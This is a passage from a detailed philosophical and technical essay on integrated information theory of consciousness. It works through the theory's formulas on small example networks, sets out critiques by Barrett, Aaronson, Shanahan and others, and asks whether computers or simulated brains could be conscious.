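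It seems more plausible to require causal connections only between the neurons that are active. The drug leaves those connections alone. Even with the unused synapses blocked, it is still true that neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not, so the woman goes on seeing the ball.

The drawback of this weaker requirement is that it may admit systems that the stronger one excludes. St Jules notes that a litre of water contains at least 10²⁵ atoms, whereas a human brain produces at most about 10¹⁴ impulses per second. Among so many interacting atoms, there might be a chain of causes and effects with the same pattern as the woman's active neurons. Shiller doubts that we could find one without grouping the atoms' states arbitrarily, and St Jules concedes that the many other forces on each atom might spoil the match. Nobody has shown that such a chain exists, but the requirement does not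 rule it out.

It does rule out the replay. If the drug had also blocked the synapses that were carrying signals, and electrodes had supplied the missing impulses, the same neurons would have fired at the same moments, but the woman would not have seen the ball.

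## Integrated information theory's requirement of intrinsic causal structure

Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that the woman in the replay experiment sees nothing, because her neurons no longer affect one another. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004 and has since revised it several times with colleagues. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version.

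IIT starts with features of experience, whereas Chalmers starts with a computation and asks which physical systems carry it out. According to IIT, a conscious system must have causal features that correspond to the features of experience, and the theory gives a formula for finding such systems. This doesn't require mapping a system's states onto an abstract machine, because on this theory a system's experience depends on how its parts affect one another and not on any program it runs.

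### From features of experience to causal requirements

The theory's starting point is that experience exists. Nobody can coherently doubt this, because the doubt would itself be an experience. The theory then lists five properties, its axioms, that are supposed to hold of every conceivable experience. For each axiom there is a postulate, a corresponding requirement on the physical system. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the axioms with someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body:

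| Every experience is … | In the example | The system's causal power must be … |
|---|---|---|
| intrinsic | The scene exists for the person who wakes, not for something else | its own: the system affects itself |
| specific | It is this experience, not a generic one | specific: the present state picks out one cause and one effect |
| unitary | The person doesn't experience the left side separately from the right | unified: no division into parts leaves it intact |
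| definite | It includes the scene in front, but not the wall behind the person's head | that of one definite set of units |
| structured | It contains a wall, a bed and a body, and the body is on the bed | structured: subsets of units have causes and effects that overlap |

The step from the second column to the third relies on Albantakis and colleagues' view that something exists physically if it can "take and make a difference", that is, if other things can affect it and it can affect them. They claim that each postulate is necessary for consciousness and that all of them together are sufficient.

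The postulates exclude different trivial cases. Putnam's rock is excluded even before the first postulate applies, because causal power concerns what would follow from every state of a system, and Putnam's construction covers only one run. The requirement that a system affect itself excludes the rock warmed by the sun. Specificity excludes a device whose parts change at random. Such a device might happen to go through the same states as a brain, but its present state would make no next state more likely than any other.

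The unity postulate excludes the clock and the dial, which never affect each other, and Zuboff's scattered neurons, which respond only to their cartridges. The definiteness postulate applies to Shagrir's three-level gates, where the same voltages implement two minds at once, one for each place we could put the threshold. IIT allows only the division of the voltages into states that gives the system the most integrated information. The last postulate, structure, mainly determines what an experience is like.

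The theory implies that no way of sorting a rock's states gives it a person's experience. Under the theory, the rock could still have some experience, since its atoms affect one another.

### What a state specifies about its cause and effect

Let S be a set of n units, each with two states, 0 and 1, so that S has N = 2ⁿ states. We set S to each state s in turn and record the probability p(x | s) that it is in state x one step later. The theory assumes that the units update in discrete steps and that, given the present state, each unit updates independently of the others.

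S usually has other units outside it. In the preprint of the same paper, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) hold all of these units fixed in their current states. Later versions do this only when calculating effects. For causes, they average over the states the outside units may have had one step earlier.

Now suppose S is in state s. Its intrinsic information about a possible next state x is

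ii_e(s, x) = p(x | s) × log₂ [ p(x | s) / p(x) ]

where p(x) is the average of p(x | r) over all N states r, or in other words the probability of x if we had put S into a random state. The logarithm measures how far s raises the probability of x above chance. The factor in front of it lowers the result if s leaves several next states open. The state x with the highest value is the system's effect state, x*.

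The formula for a possible previous state c is similar:

ii_c(s, c) = p_c(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / p(s) ]

Here p_c(c | s) is p(s | c) divided by the sum of p(s | r) over all states r. It is the probability that S was in c a step ago given that it is now in s, assuming all earlier states were equally likely to begin with. The best c is the cause state, c*. The theory's unit for both quantities is the ibit, a bit weighted by a probability.

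We can work this out for two small systems. In the swapping pair, units A and B each copy the other. This is the two-component automaton that a clock and a dial could imitate under Chalmers's weaker definition. In the self-copying pair, each unit copies itself:

| Present state of A, B | Next state of the swapping pair | Next state of the self-copying pair |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 01 |
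| 10 | 01 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

If both pairs are in state 10, the swapping pair moves to 01 with probability 1. From a random starting state it would reach 01 with probability ¼, since only one of the four states leads there. Its intrinsic information about its next state is therefore 1 × log₂(1 / ¼) = 2 ibits. The self-copying pair stays in 10, and the same calculation gives 2 ibits. Each state also has exactly one predecessor, so both pairs have 2 ibits about their previous state too, and we can't yet tell the pairs apart by this measure.

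### Cutting the system at its weakest point

To test for unity, we divide the system into parts and see how much the division costs. A partition θ splits S into two or more parts and cuts each part's incoming connections, its outgoing connections, or both. To cut a connection, we replace its signal with a random one. If p_θ stands for probabilities after the cut, the losses are

φ_e(θ) = p(x* | s) × log₂ [ p(x* | s) / p_θ(x* | s) ]

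φ_c(θ) = p_c(c* | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c*) / p_θ(s | c*) ]

and φ(θ) is the smaller of the two. One-way cuts matter because a unit that only sends signals to the others, or only receives them, is not really part of the system. Cutting the unused direction costs nothing, so the formula gives any system with such a unit a value of zero.

The system's integrated information, φ_s, is the loss at its weakest point. We can't simply choose the partition with the smallest loss. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, explain that separating a single unit from a large system usually costs less than cutting the system in half, even if the two halves are barely connected. In version 4.0, one therefore divides each loss by

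K(θ) = |S₁| × |X₁| + |S₂| × |X₂| + …

where |S₁| is the number of units in the first part, |X₁| is the number of units whose signals to that part we cut, and so on for the other parts. K(θ) counts the possible connections across the cut. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, prove that it is also the largest loss the cut could cause. The weakest point is the partition with the lowest φ(θ)/K(θ), but φ_s is the loss φ(θ) itself, without the division.

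For our two pairs the results are:

| Connections cut | K | Swapping pair: p_θ(x* given s) | Swapping pair: loss | Loss / K | Self-copying pair: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B to A | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | ¼ | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Cutting the self-copying pair loses nothing, so its φ_s is 0 and it isn't one system. For the swapping pair, all three partitions tie as the weakest. Albantakis and colleagues then choose the one with the largest undivided loss, so φ_s is 2 ibits, although cutting a single connection loses only 1. Their example of a ring of six slightly unreliable copying units confirms this reading. The weakest cut divides the ring in half. Cutting one of the two connections between the halves loses about 0.87 ibits and cutting both loses about 1.75, and they report a φ_s of 1.74.

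Balduzzi and Tononi resolved such ties the other way in 2008, by choosing the smallest loss. Their rule would give the swapping pair 1 ibit in our table.

A complex is a set of units with a higher φ_s than any set that overlaps it, and according to the theory only complexes are conscious. In the swapping pair, neither unit has power over itself on its own, because its next state depends only on the other unit. The pair is therefore a complex. In the self-copying pair, each unit on its own has 1 ibit about its past and future, so each is a complex by itself. According to version 4.0, then, the swapping pair contains one conscious subject and the self-copying pair contains two.

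### Systems that never err

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) have since changed the formula in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* so that both pairs score zero. They argue that a unit that always copies itself perfectly has no alternatives from its own point of view. An experimenter can set it to 0 and then to 1 and compare the results, but if nobody interferes, a unit in state 1 stays there. They say a system must leave some alternatives open and also favour one of them to make a difference to itself.

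Mayner and colleagues measure the openness of a system's effect by −log₂ p(x* | s), which is zero if the effect is certain, and they treat its cause the same way. A system's φ_s can't exceed this quantity. If each unit in the swapping pair copies the other correctly 90% of the time, the probability of the effect state is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The old formula gives 0.81 × log₂(0.81 / 0.25), about 1.37 ibits, but the new limit is −log₂ 0.81, about 0.30, so φ_s is 0.30. At 99.9% reliability, φ_s falls to 0.003. For a single unit that imperfectly copies itself, they calculate that φ_s peaks at 0.427 ibits, when the unit copies itself correctly 74.4% of the time. The self-copying pair still scores zero as a pair, with or without errors.

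Consciousness could still be compatible with deterministic physics under this change. Mayner and colleagues point out that many microscopic states can realize the same state of a larger unit, such as a group of neurons, so the larger unit may have open alternatives even if its microscopic parts behave almost deterministically.

Still, the change reverses how the theory treats perfect reliability without changing its axioms. In the preprint of version 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues expected high values in the cortex partly because neurons interact nearly deterministically. Mayner and colleagues cite evidence that brains operate between rigid order and randomness. Both descriptions may be true of brains at different levels, but neither gives the theory much support if either can be counted in its favor.

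### Content without an interpreter

To find a complex's structure, we apply similar formulas to every subset of its units. When we calculate what one subset does, we replace the signals from the other units with random ones. A subset forms a distinction if it has a cause and an effect that it would lose if we divided it. The distinction's value, φ_d, is the smaller of these two losses. The distinction counts as part of the structure only if its cause and effect agree with c* and x*, the cause and effect of the whole system.

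Two distinctions are related if their causes or effects include the same unit in the same state. The value of a relation is

φ_r = (number of shared units) × (lowest φ_d per unit among the related distinctions)

where φ_d per unit is φ_d divided by the number of units in that distinction's cause and effect together. A unit that appears in both in the same state counts once. The sum of all these φ_d and φ_r is Φ, which the theory takes to be the quantity of consciousness.

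For the swapping pair in state 10, under the 2023 formulas, this takes only a few lines:

- A is on. So B was on a step ago, and B will be on a step from now. This is a distinction worth 1 ibit.
- B is off. So A was off and will be off, which is another distinction worth 1 ibit.
- A and B together specify nothing that they don't specify separately, so they form no distinction as a pair.
- Each distinction has the same unit in the same state as its cause and its effect. The theory counts this as a relation of the distinction to itself, worth 1 ibit.

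Φ is therefore 4 ibits. The ring of six units has a Φ of 7.65. Another network of six units, with denser and more varied connections, has 24 distinctions, over 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747.

IIT identifies an experience with this structure. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, write that an experience feels as it does in an absolute sense, "not relative to something else". In terms of conscious representation, a state presents the form of the structure to its subject. Nobody has to interpret or use the state, so IIT avoids the regress of interpreters that threatened observer-chosen mappings.

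The theory's most developed example is the experience of space. Suppose the units C, D, E and F stand in a row and neighbours affect each other. The group CDE forms a distinction because we can't divide it without cutting a connection, and its cause and effect both concern C, D and E. C and F don't form one, because no connection links them directly. The distinctions correspond to unbroken stretches of the row. Some contain others, some partly overlap, and two that overlap combine into a longer one. Grasso and colleagues argue that regions of visual space are related in these same ways. A flat grid, like the arrangement of neurons in early visual cortex, gives a two-dimensional field. They treat felt time similarly, using connections that run one way.

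When the woman looks at the red ball, this account covers the round region it occupies in her visual field, but not yet the ball's redness. Grasso and colleagues describe their account of colours and similar qualities as a proof of concept and an open research programme. Their account of how we recognise something as a familiar object is still under development.

The theory deals well with the arbitrary labels that were a problem for mapping accounts. Its formulas contain only probabilities, so swapping the names 0 and 1 throughout leaves every value the same. A gate that computes AND under one labelling and OR under the other has a single causal structure. So two experiences can differ only if the forms of their structures differ. If one unit is active when the woman sees red and another when she sees green, but the two units have matching places in the whole, that isn't enough to make the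 experiences different.

The theory also implies that any grid of this kind within a complex contributes a feeling of extended space, whatever its units normally respond to. Experiments might test this bold claim. Grasso and colleagues predict that changing the structure would change what a person experiences even if neural activity and behaviour remain comparable.

On this view, content does not depend on the outside world, so the woman could have the same structure while dreaming of the ball. Albantakis and colleagues do not list reference to the world among the essential properties of experience, because they think an experience without it is conceivable. They leave it to further work to explain how structures inside a head come to match things outside it.

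### Silent and disabled units

In the swapping pair, B is off, but it still contributes to the structure. B could have been on, in which case A would have been on at the next step. B's being off therefore raises the probability that A will be off next from ½ to 1. If we jam B so that it can only be off, A will still be off at the next step. But B no longer has an alternative state, so it can't raise the probability of anything, and the pair stops being a complex.

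Albantakis and colleagues calculate the same contrast for a network of five units:

| Fifth unit | Units in the complex | Distinctions | Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 5 | 21 | 10.79 |
| off | 5 | about as many, with different causes and effects | somewhat higher |
| disabled in the off position | 4 | 14 | 3.31 |

Proponents of integrated information theory conclude that a system can be conscious while all its units are silent, as long as the units still work, and that disabling those units would end the experience. They suggest that this kind of silence may occur during the contentless awareness that some meditators report.

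IIT thus rejects Maudlin's supervenience claim. Blocking the woman's unused synapses changes the transition probabilities, so on the theory it may also change her experience. A proponent can reply that the power to respond is a present physical property of her brain, just as a glass is brittle even while nobody is dropping it. This reply seems fair and explains how a part that does nothing could still matter, but it does not make it easier to believe that blocking an unused synapse alters what someone sees.

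We can't settle the matter from her report. Albantakis and colleagues even predict that someone who completely loses part of the complex will not notice anything missing.

### Which units, and at what grain

The calculations above took the units as given. In a brain, the units might be regions, groups of neurons, single neurons or molecules. A step might last a second or a microsecond. A neuron might have two states, silent and firing, or 256, one for each number of impulses from 0 to 255. According to IIT, the observer does not choose among these options. The real combination of units, time step and states is the one with the highest φ_s. A group of smaller parts can be a unit only if its own φ_s is higher than that of any subset of its parts.

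Mayner and colleagues test this rule on two noisy gates that approximate AND. The gates can be treated as two units or as a single larger unit that is on when both gates are on. In *Intrinsic Units*, a 2024 paper on choosing the grain, the larger unit counted as the real one when the gates' error parameter was 0.05. Under the revised formula for φ_s, it counts as real only if the parameter is above 0.096, so at 0.05 the revision changes which description counts as the real one.

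Letting the highest value decide also requires a limit on which descriptions may compete. We can describe the swapping pair by A and D, where D is 1 if A and B differ. When A and B swap, D stays the same, so its next state depends only on itself. A changes if D is 1 and stays the same if D is 0. In this description A never affects D, and we can cut the connection from A to D at no cost. The swapping pair, with 2 ibits under the 2023 formula, now has none:

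| A, B | A, D | Next A, B | Next A, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

This is the problem that the second circuit raised for intrinsic computational functionalism, since both descriptions are equally accurate. Albantakis and colleagues avoid it by starting from the smallest units that someone can observe and manipulate, and building larger ones only by grouping these. A and B are separate pieces of hardware, and D is a fact about both. That answer is reasonable for circuits. The theory removes the observer's choice of labels and replaces the choice of grain with a rule, but it depends on there being natural smallest parts that we can identify through physics.

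Ties between overlapping sets create another difficulty. Suppose B exchanges signals equally with A and with C, so that the two overlapping pairs have the same φ_s, and this value is higher than that of all three units together. Albantakis and colleagues then reject both pairs and take the next best set that has no equal, which might be the trio. If the connection between A and B were even slightly stronger, the subject would consist of those two units instead of all three. Exact ties are probably rare in noisy physical systems, but near-ties may not be, and a tiny physical change could then shift the borders of a subject.

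### Memory and continuous quantities

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, review the theory sympathetically but conclude that its measures are not well defined for real physical systems. They develop an argument that Barrett and Mediano published in 2019. The formulas require the probability of the next state given only the present one. Under many descriptions of a system, no such probability exists, because the next state also depends on earlier ones. A pendulum's present position, for instance, doesn't determine where it will be a moment later, because it could be swinging left or right, and knowing its earlier position would help predict this.

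We can add the missing information, here the pendulum's velocity, to the description. But IIT requires us to compare all descriptions, including those with too little information, and we can't say that one description has the highest φ_s if φ_s has no value for the others. Barrett and colleagues add that the usual models of brain activity have memory in this sense. Barrett and Mediano considered treating all past histories as equally likely, but the result does not always settle on a stable value as we include longer histories.

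Continuous quantities cause a separate problem because the theory treats all states of a unit as equally likely. If a voltage has no strict upper or lower limit, probability cannot be spread evenly over its values. We could divide the voltages into steps, but then the result may depend on the number of steps. Under the 2023 formula, a unit that perfectly copies itself has 1 ibit if we distinguish two levels and 8 if we distinguish 256. Noise limits this growth in practice, but Barrett and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the measures stay finite as the steps become smaller. They also point out that the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields, not discrete units, and suggest that integrated information theory may need to be reformulated in terms of fields.

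Nobody has calculated φ_s for a real physical system. The evidence from brains comes from simpler measures, of which the perturbational complexity index is the most successful. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in wakefulness, as IIT predicts, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues argue that such measures are proxies for Φ and not approximations to it, because nobody can say how far a measurement is from a quantity with no defined value. They also note that the results fit weaker versions of the theory and arguably some of its rivals. The results support a link between consciousness and rich, widespread interaction in the brain, but they don't establish whether IIT's exact formula is right.

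### How much follows from the axioms

Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axioms to postulates as an inference to a good explanation, so they don't claim to deduce the postulates. They argue that the postulates are sufficient for consciousness because experience has no essential properties beyond those in the axioms, so a conscious system needs no physical properties beyond those in the postulates. This doesn't follow, because things that aren't experiences could share the properties that all experiences have. Every song can be heard and has a beginning and an end, but the same is true of a cough. Even if the axioms list everything that all experiences have in common, a system could have the causal counterpart of each item without having any experience.

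Getting from the axioms to the formula requires further assumptions. Albantakis and colleagues point out that their measure of intrinsic information is the only one that satisfies three conditions, which they call causality, specificity and intrinsicality. This constrains the formula, but one still has to accept those conditions as the right reading of the axioms, and the rules for ties and normalisation are additional. Barrett and colleagues observe that even if someone repaired the formula for physical systems, they would still have to prove that no other formula fits the axioms. The recent change to the treatment of reliable systems suggests that such a proof is a long way off.

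Barrett and colleagues do not dispute the axioms. They consider exclusion, the axiom that experience is definite, a reasonable assumption, but say it is the only axiom that is arguably not obvious from introspection. Their doubt seems justified, because the axiom and its postulate concern different things. A woman looking at a red ball can tell that her experience includes the ball and excludes the wall behind her. She can't tell whether some smaller set of her neurons also has its own experience, since she would not have access to it. The postulate excludes that possibility, and without it the theory could not rule out a second subject in Shagrir's gates.

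The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch objected in 2019 that exclusion also conflicts with the axiom that experience is intrinsic. If we connected the swapping pair to other units so that the larger system had a higher φ_s, the pair would stop being a subject, even if A and B still affected each other as before. Whether a system is conscious would then depend on what lies outside it. Barrett and colleagues reply that "intrinsic" need only mean independent of any observer's point of view, and that a system's surroundings may still make a difference. That reading removes the contradiction and keeps the kind of intrinsicality needed to rule out trivial implementations, because relabelling the pair's states does not connect it to other units.

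## What integrated information theory excludes and what it lets in

If experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, a machine could do everything a conscious system does and still feel nothing. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked this out for two systems small enough to calculate. One is a network of four two-state units, P, Q, R and S, which affect one another in loops and produce a stream of 0s and 1s. The other is a basic stored-program computer, which carries out instructions from its memory in order. It simulates the network and always gives the same output.

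Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) report in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that the network has a Φ of 391.25 ibits. They report that the computer has 117 units, about thirty times as many as the network, but a Φ of less than 6. Findlay and colleagues argue that this conclusion holds whatever the simulated network does. On their reading of IIT, a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the person's neurons, without having the person's experience.

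### How a faithful simulation loses integration

The swapping pair, whose units A and B copy each other, shows what can go wrong. A very small computer can simulate it with two memory cells, a and b, and a spare cell t:

| Tick | Instruction | a, b, t afterwards | Influence between cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 1, 0, 0 | |
| 1 | copy a into t | 1, 0, 1 | a affects t |
| 2 | copy b into a | 0, 0, 1 | b affects a |
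| 3 | copy t into b | 0, 1, 1 | t affects b |

After three ticks, a and b have exchanged values, as A and B do in one step. But within any single tick, influence between the cells runs only one way. Cutting the connections in the other direction changes nothing, so the three cells together have no integrated information.

If we count three ticks as one step and leave out t, we seem to recover the swapping pair. So we have to examine a computer over longer steps as well as tick by tick. IIT selects the grain with the highest φ_s, and someone who thinks computers can be conscious might hope that some way of grouping the 117 units recovers P, Q, R and S.

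Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* why the theory restricts such groupings. A large unit may contain several small ones and take several ticks to update, but it must have specific and irreducible causal power of its own. Otherwise, an integrated whole would be built from parts that lack integration. This requirement is hard to meet in a computer because one processor updates P, Q, R and S in turn. A group that includes all the machinery for updating P also includes the machinery for updating Q, while a group that contains only P's memory cell leaves out the machinery that changes P.

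Under IIT, whether a computer is conscious therefore depends on its hardware. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer breaks down into many parts without much causal structure, whatever software it runs, but a silicon brain with a causal structure close to that of a natural brain would be conscious as we are. Chandaria and colleagues suggest that neuromorphic chips, whose circuits work in parallel and feed back on one another as neurons do, would be better candidates than ordinary processors. The same simulated brain could then be conscious on a neuromorphic chip but not on an ordinary processor. Marshall and colleagues say that under IIT no computer is conscious in virtue of the functions it performs, but they leave open whether some computers might be conscious because of their physical causal power.

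The figures for PQRS also predate the formula that Mayner and colleagues introduced in 2026, which gives every deterministic system a φ_s of zero. PQRS is deterministic, so under that formula it wouldn't be conscious either, and someone would have to repeat the comparison with a slightly noisy network.

### Algorithms and hardware

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma respond to the common argument that a simulation can't be conscious, just as a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet. They reply that whether the comparison holds depends on what consciousness is. If consciousness consists in a certain causal organisation that the computer physically has, then calling the process a simulation makes no difference.

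Kanai and Ma distinguish external simulation, implementation and intrinsic realisation, which the word "simulation" tends to blur. A weather model externally simulates a storm because people interpret its numbers as pressures and wind speeds. They use "implementation" roughly as Chalmers does. Intrinsic realisation also requires that the states be real distinctions within the system that affect how it behaves. Kanai and Ma think intrinsic realisation is what matters for consciousness. They don't claim that today's computers achieve it, only that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must identify the structure it lacks.

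Findlay and colleagues can identify one, the network's pattern of distinctions and relations. But the memory cells a and b also seem to meet Kanai and Ma's condition. They are separate physical parts, and if we set a to 1 before the program starts, b will be 1 three ticks later. The question is whether an influence that passes through shared machinery, one instruction at a time, counts in the same way as a direct connection. IIT implies a definite answer, but someone who doesn't already accept the theory has little reason to accept that answer.

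Chandaria and colleagues distinguish a system's input-output behaviour, its algorithm and the causal structure of its hardware. Software can be highly integrated as an algorithm even if the machine running it is not. They classify IIT as a kind of functionalism about causal structure because, under the theory, two systems with the same causal structure would have the same experience whatever they were made of.

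They also say that PQRS and its simulating computer share only their behaviour and not their algorithm. If so, a computational functionalist could agree that the two differ in experience, and the comparison would not count against computational functionalism. But the claim seems too quick, because if the computer stores the values of P, Q, R and S in four separate places and updates each by the network's rules, then by Chalmers's definition it implements the network's automaton along with a more complicated one. A functionalist who thinks the network's automaton is sufficient for some experience would then have to ascribe that experience to both machines, and so would disagree with IIT.

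### Twin Tononi

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, tries to show that IIT's conclusion is hard to accept. He imagines tiny robots that take over Tononi's neurons one at a time, without his knowledge. Each robot sends its neuron's inputs to an outside computer, which calculates the response and sends it back. Once the computer has taken over two connected neurons, it simulates the connection too, so the physical loops gradually disappear. The connections have to be simulated because electronic neurons wired together like the originals might keep the brain's high Φ.

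Eventually the computer does everything. Shanahan calls the result Twin Tononi. Twin Tononi behaves exactly as Tononi would, so he defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. When somebody shows him what is happening in his head, he must reject the evidence, deny that he is conscious, or withdraw his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects him to withdraw the objection.

In a second version, someone tortures Twin Tononi and then restores the biological brain, with its neurons adjusted to match what happened in the meantime. Tononi remembers agony, but IIT implies that nobody felt any. Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to go through it again, with all memory of it erased before the switch back. If the theory is right, nobody would suffer and Tononi should accept, but Shanahan doubts that even its most committed supporter would.

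Few people would, but that is weak evidence about whether the theory is true, because someone 95% sure that the simulation feels nothing could still sensibly refuse a 5% chance of torture at that price. Mallah's partial-brain argument also showed that a person's reports can stay the same while the experience shrinks, so Twin Tononi's protests don't settle the matter.

Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is more damaging. IIT's axioms are supposed to be certain, but nobody measures their own Φ before saying "I am conscious". Twin Tononi would say the same thing through a matching chain of causes, and he would write down the same axioms and find them just as obvious. A defender can reply that the connections that give the real Tononi's brain its high Φ are among the causes of what he says. That is true, but he would have said the same words without those connections, so his words are no evidence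 that he has them. Other theories on which experience can vary while behaviour stays the same also have this problem, but it is worse for IIT because IIT takes its axioms from introspection. Shanahan rejects neither IIT nor functionalism. He thinks integrated information may be scientifically useful without settling in advance how we should regard a simulated brain.

### A simple network that outscores a brain

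IIT denies experience to a simulated person, but Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) that it does not deny experience to simple electronics. He allows that high integrated information may be necessary for consciousness, but argues that it can't be sufficient.

He used an earlier form of the measure. Divide a system of n units into parts A and B. Fix B's present state, put A into a random state, and let H(A→B) be the number of bits of uncertainty this creates in B's next state. Then

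Φ(A, B) = H(A→B) + H(B→A).

The system's weakest split is the one where this value, divided by the number of units in the smaller part, is lowest. The system's Φ is the value for that split before we divide by the number of units.

In Aaronson's system, each of n units holds a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by p. At every step, the system uses its n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates the polynomial's value at n points, one for each unit. When p is sufficiently larger than n, every group of units depends on every other group as much as possible. All divisions of the system then tie for the weakest, and the definition he was using had no rule for breaking ties. He therefore used half as many points and assigned each to two units, which makes one division the weakest.

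With four units and p = 11, his recipe gives these rules:

- units 1 and 2 both become x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄
- units 3 and 4 both become x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 8x₄

One random unit carries log₂ 11 bits, about 3.46. In multiples of that amount, the possible divisions come out as follows:

| Division | Φ(A, B) | Divided by size of smaller part |
|---|---|---|
| any one unit from the other three | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
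| 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 from 2 and 3 | 4 | 2 |

The weakest division separates units 1 and 2 from units 3 and 4, so Φ is 2 × 3.46, or about 6.9 bits. That is half of all the information the four units can hold. In general,

Φ = (n/2) × log₂ p,

which grows without limit as we add units. Aaronson estimates that with about 10¹⁴ units the system would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Yet all it does is evaluate a polynomial, as the error-correcting codes in CD and DVD players do.

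Aaronson considers two objections. The first is that a gate in a real circuit can't have billions of wires. But a network called an expander spreads information widely even if each gate has only three wires, because any group of gates on one side connects to a larger group on the other, until the connections reach every gate. Aaronson didn't work out a complete example with a proven value, though he is confident that one exists. The second objection is that his system only turns inputs into outputs and lacks the feedback that IIT requires. He answers that we can feed the result back in and repeat the calculation.

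The 2026 formula gives a perfectly reliable version of this system a φ_s of zero, but that hardly removes the problem. For n units that each work 90% of the time, the formula's upper limit is −n × log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15n ibits. The actual φ_s could be lower, but this limit also grows with the number of units, so a large network with slightly faulty gates might still score very high.

### Tononi's conscious grid

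Tononi wrote a long reply, which Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, quotes and answers. Tononi accepts that a large expander made of XOR gates, which compare their inputs, would be conscious. He adds that even an ordinary square grid of such gates would be. How Φ grows with the number of gates n depends on how many connections we must cut to divide the network:

| Arrangement | Growth of Φ | Connections across an even division |
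|---|---|---|
| line | stays roughly constant | one |
| square grid | about √n | about √n |
| expander | about n | a fixed share of all connections |

A grid of a million gates therefore has a Φ of about a thousand in suitable units, and a larger grid would have a higher Φ. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that, under IIT, the grid would be conscious but a conventional computer simulating it would not.

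Tononi tries to make the conscious grid seem less strange by asking us to stare at a blank wall. He thinks a grid's causal relations could account for the spatial structure we see there, an idea that Grasso and colleagues later developed. Aaronson objects that a rope also looks structured, with points to the left and right of one another, but a line of gates has too little integrated information to count as conscious. His objection seems fair, since our experience of a wall shows at most what a brain needs to have that experience, not that everything with a similar layout has it too.

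A critic in Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* asks whether calling a grid more conscious than a person means that it has more experiences or more intense ones, and finds neither plausible. On the current theory, it means that the grid has a larger sum of distinctions and relations. A huge grid would presumably experience a vast empty space, without thoughts, colours or pain. That is less absurd than a grid with a rich mental life, but Aaronson would still call it a mistake.

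### May intuition count against a theory?

Tononi wants to test theories against facts about the brain rather than common sense, which he says is a poor guide because it once led people to believe that the sun goes round the earth. For example, the cerebellum has 69 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex only 16 billion, but removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness. IIT can explain this by the lack of connections between the cerebellum's modules.

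Aaronson replies that we need some clear cases to know what we mean by "conscious". If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, we would throw it away, because part of what we mean by "hot" is that boiling water is hotter than ice. He thinks that part of what we mean by "conscious" is, similarly, that awake humans are conscious and walls are not, and that we want a theory for hard cases such as fish, fetuses and possible AIs.

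Adam McKenty, a commenter on Aaronson's post, found a weakness in the comparison. We can feel the heat of many things, but each of us is directly aware of consciousness in only one system. People who had only ever felt heat in an electric kettle might conclude that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no plug. Our confidence that a grid feels nothing may similarly come from how little it resembles us.

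This weakens the appeal to intuition, but it doesn't help Tononi much, because his own evidence relies on similar judgements. Aaronson asks how anyone knows that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own, separate from the one that speaks. Anyone who finds this obvious enough to use as evidence for IIT should accept the same kind of judgement about the grid as evidence against it.

A defender could say, more cautiously, that removing the cerebellum shows it is not part of the consciousness we can report, as IIT predicts. This is a success for the theory, but it concerns the boundary of a subject we already know exists. It does not support the claim that integrated information is enough for experience in a grid, which nobody can question or examine first awake and then asleep. Intuition may be weak evidence about grids, but there is hardly any other evidence, and the argument from the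 axioms to sufficiency has a gap. It therefore seems reasonable to count the grid as evidence against the theory, though not as a refutation.

### Contrived mappings and simple machines

A supposed case of consciousness can be called "trivial" for two different reasons. Putnam's rock is trivial because it depends on a contrived mapping. The grid needs no such mapping, because flipping one gate affects its neighbours whatever we call the two states. It is trivial in the sense that its causal structure, though real, is very simple.

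Shevlin, in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*, turns simple systems of this kind into a general test:

1. According to some theory, any system with a certain mechanism has conscious states.
2. It is possible to build or design a simple system with that mechanism.
3. The simple system isn't conscious.

The mechanism is therefore not sufficient, and the theory is false. Shevlin suspects that the argument works against most leading theories. Higher-order thought theory, for instance, holds that a state is conscious if the subject has a thought about it. A programmer could connect a camera to one unit that models the surroundings and add another that records which state the first is in. Shevlin doesn't work out such machines in detail, and presents the argument as a challenge that applies if someone can build them. He thinks Aaronson has already supplied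 one for IIT.

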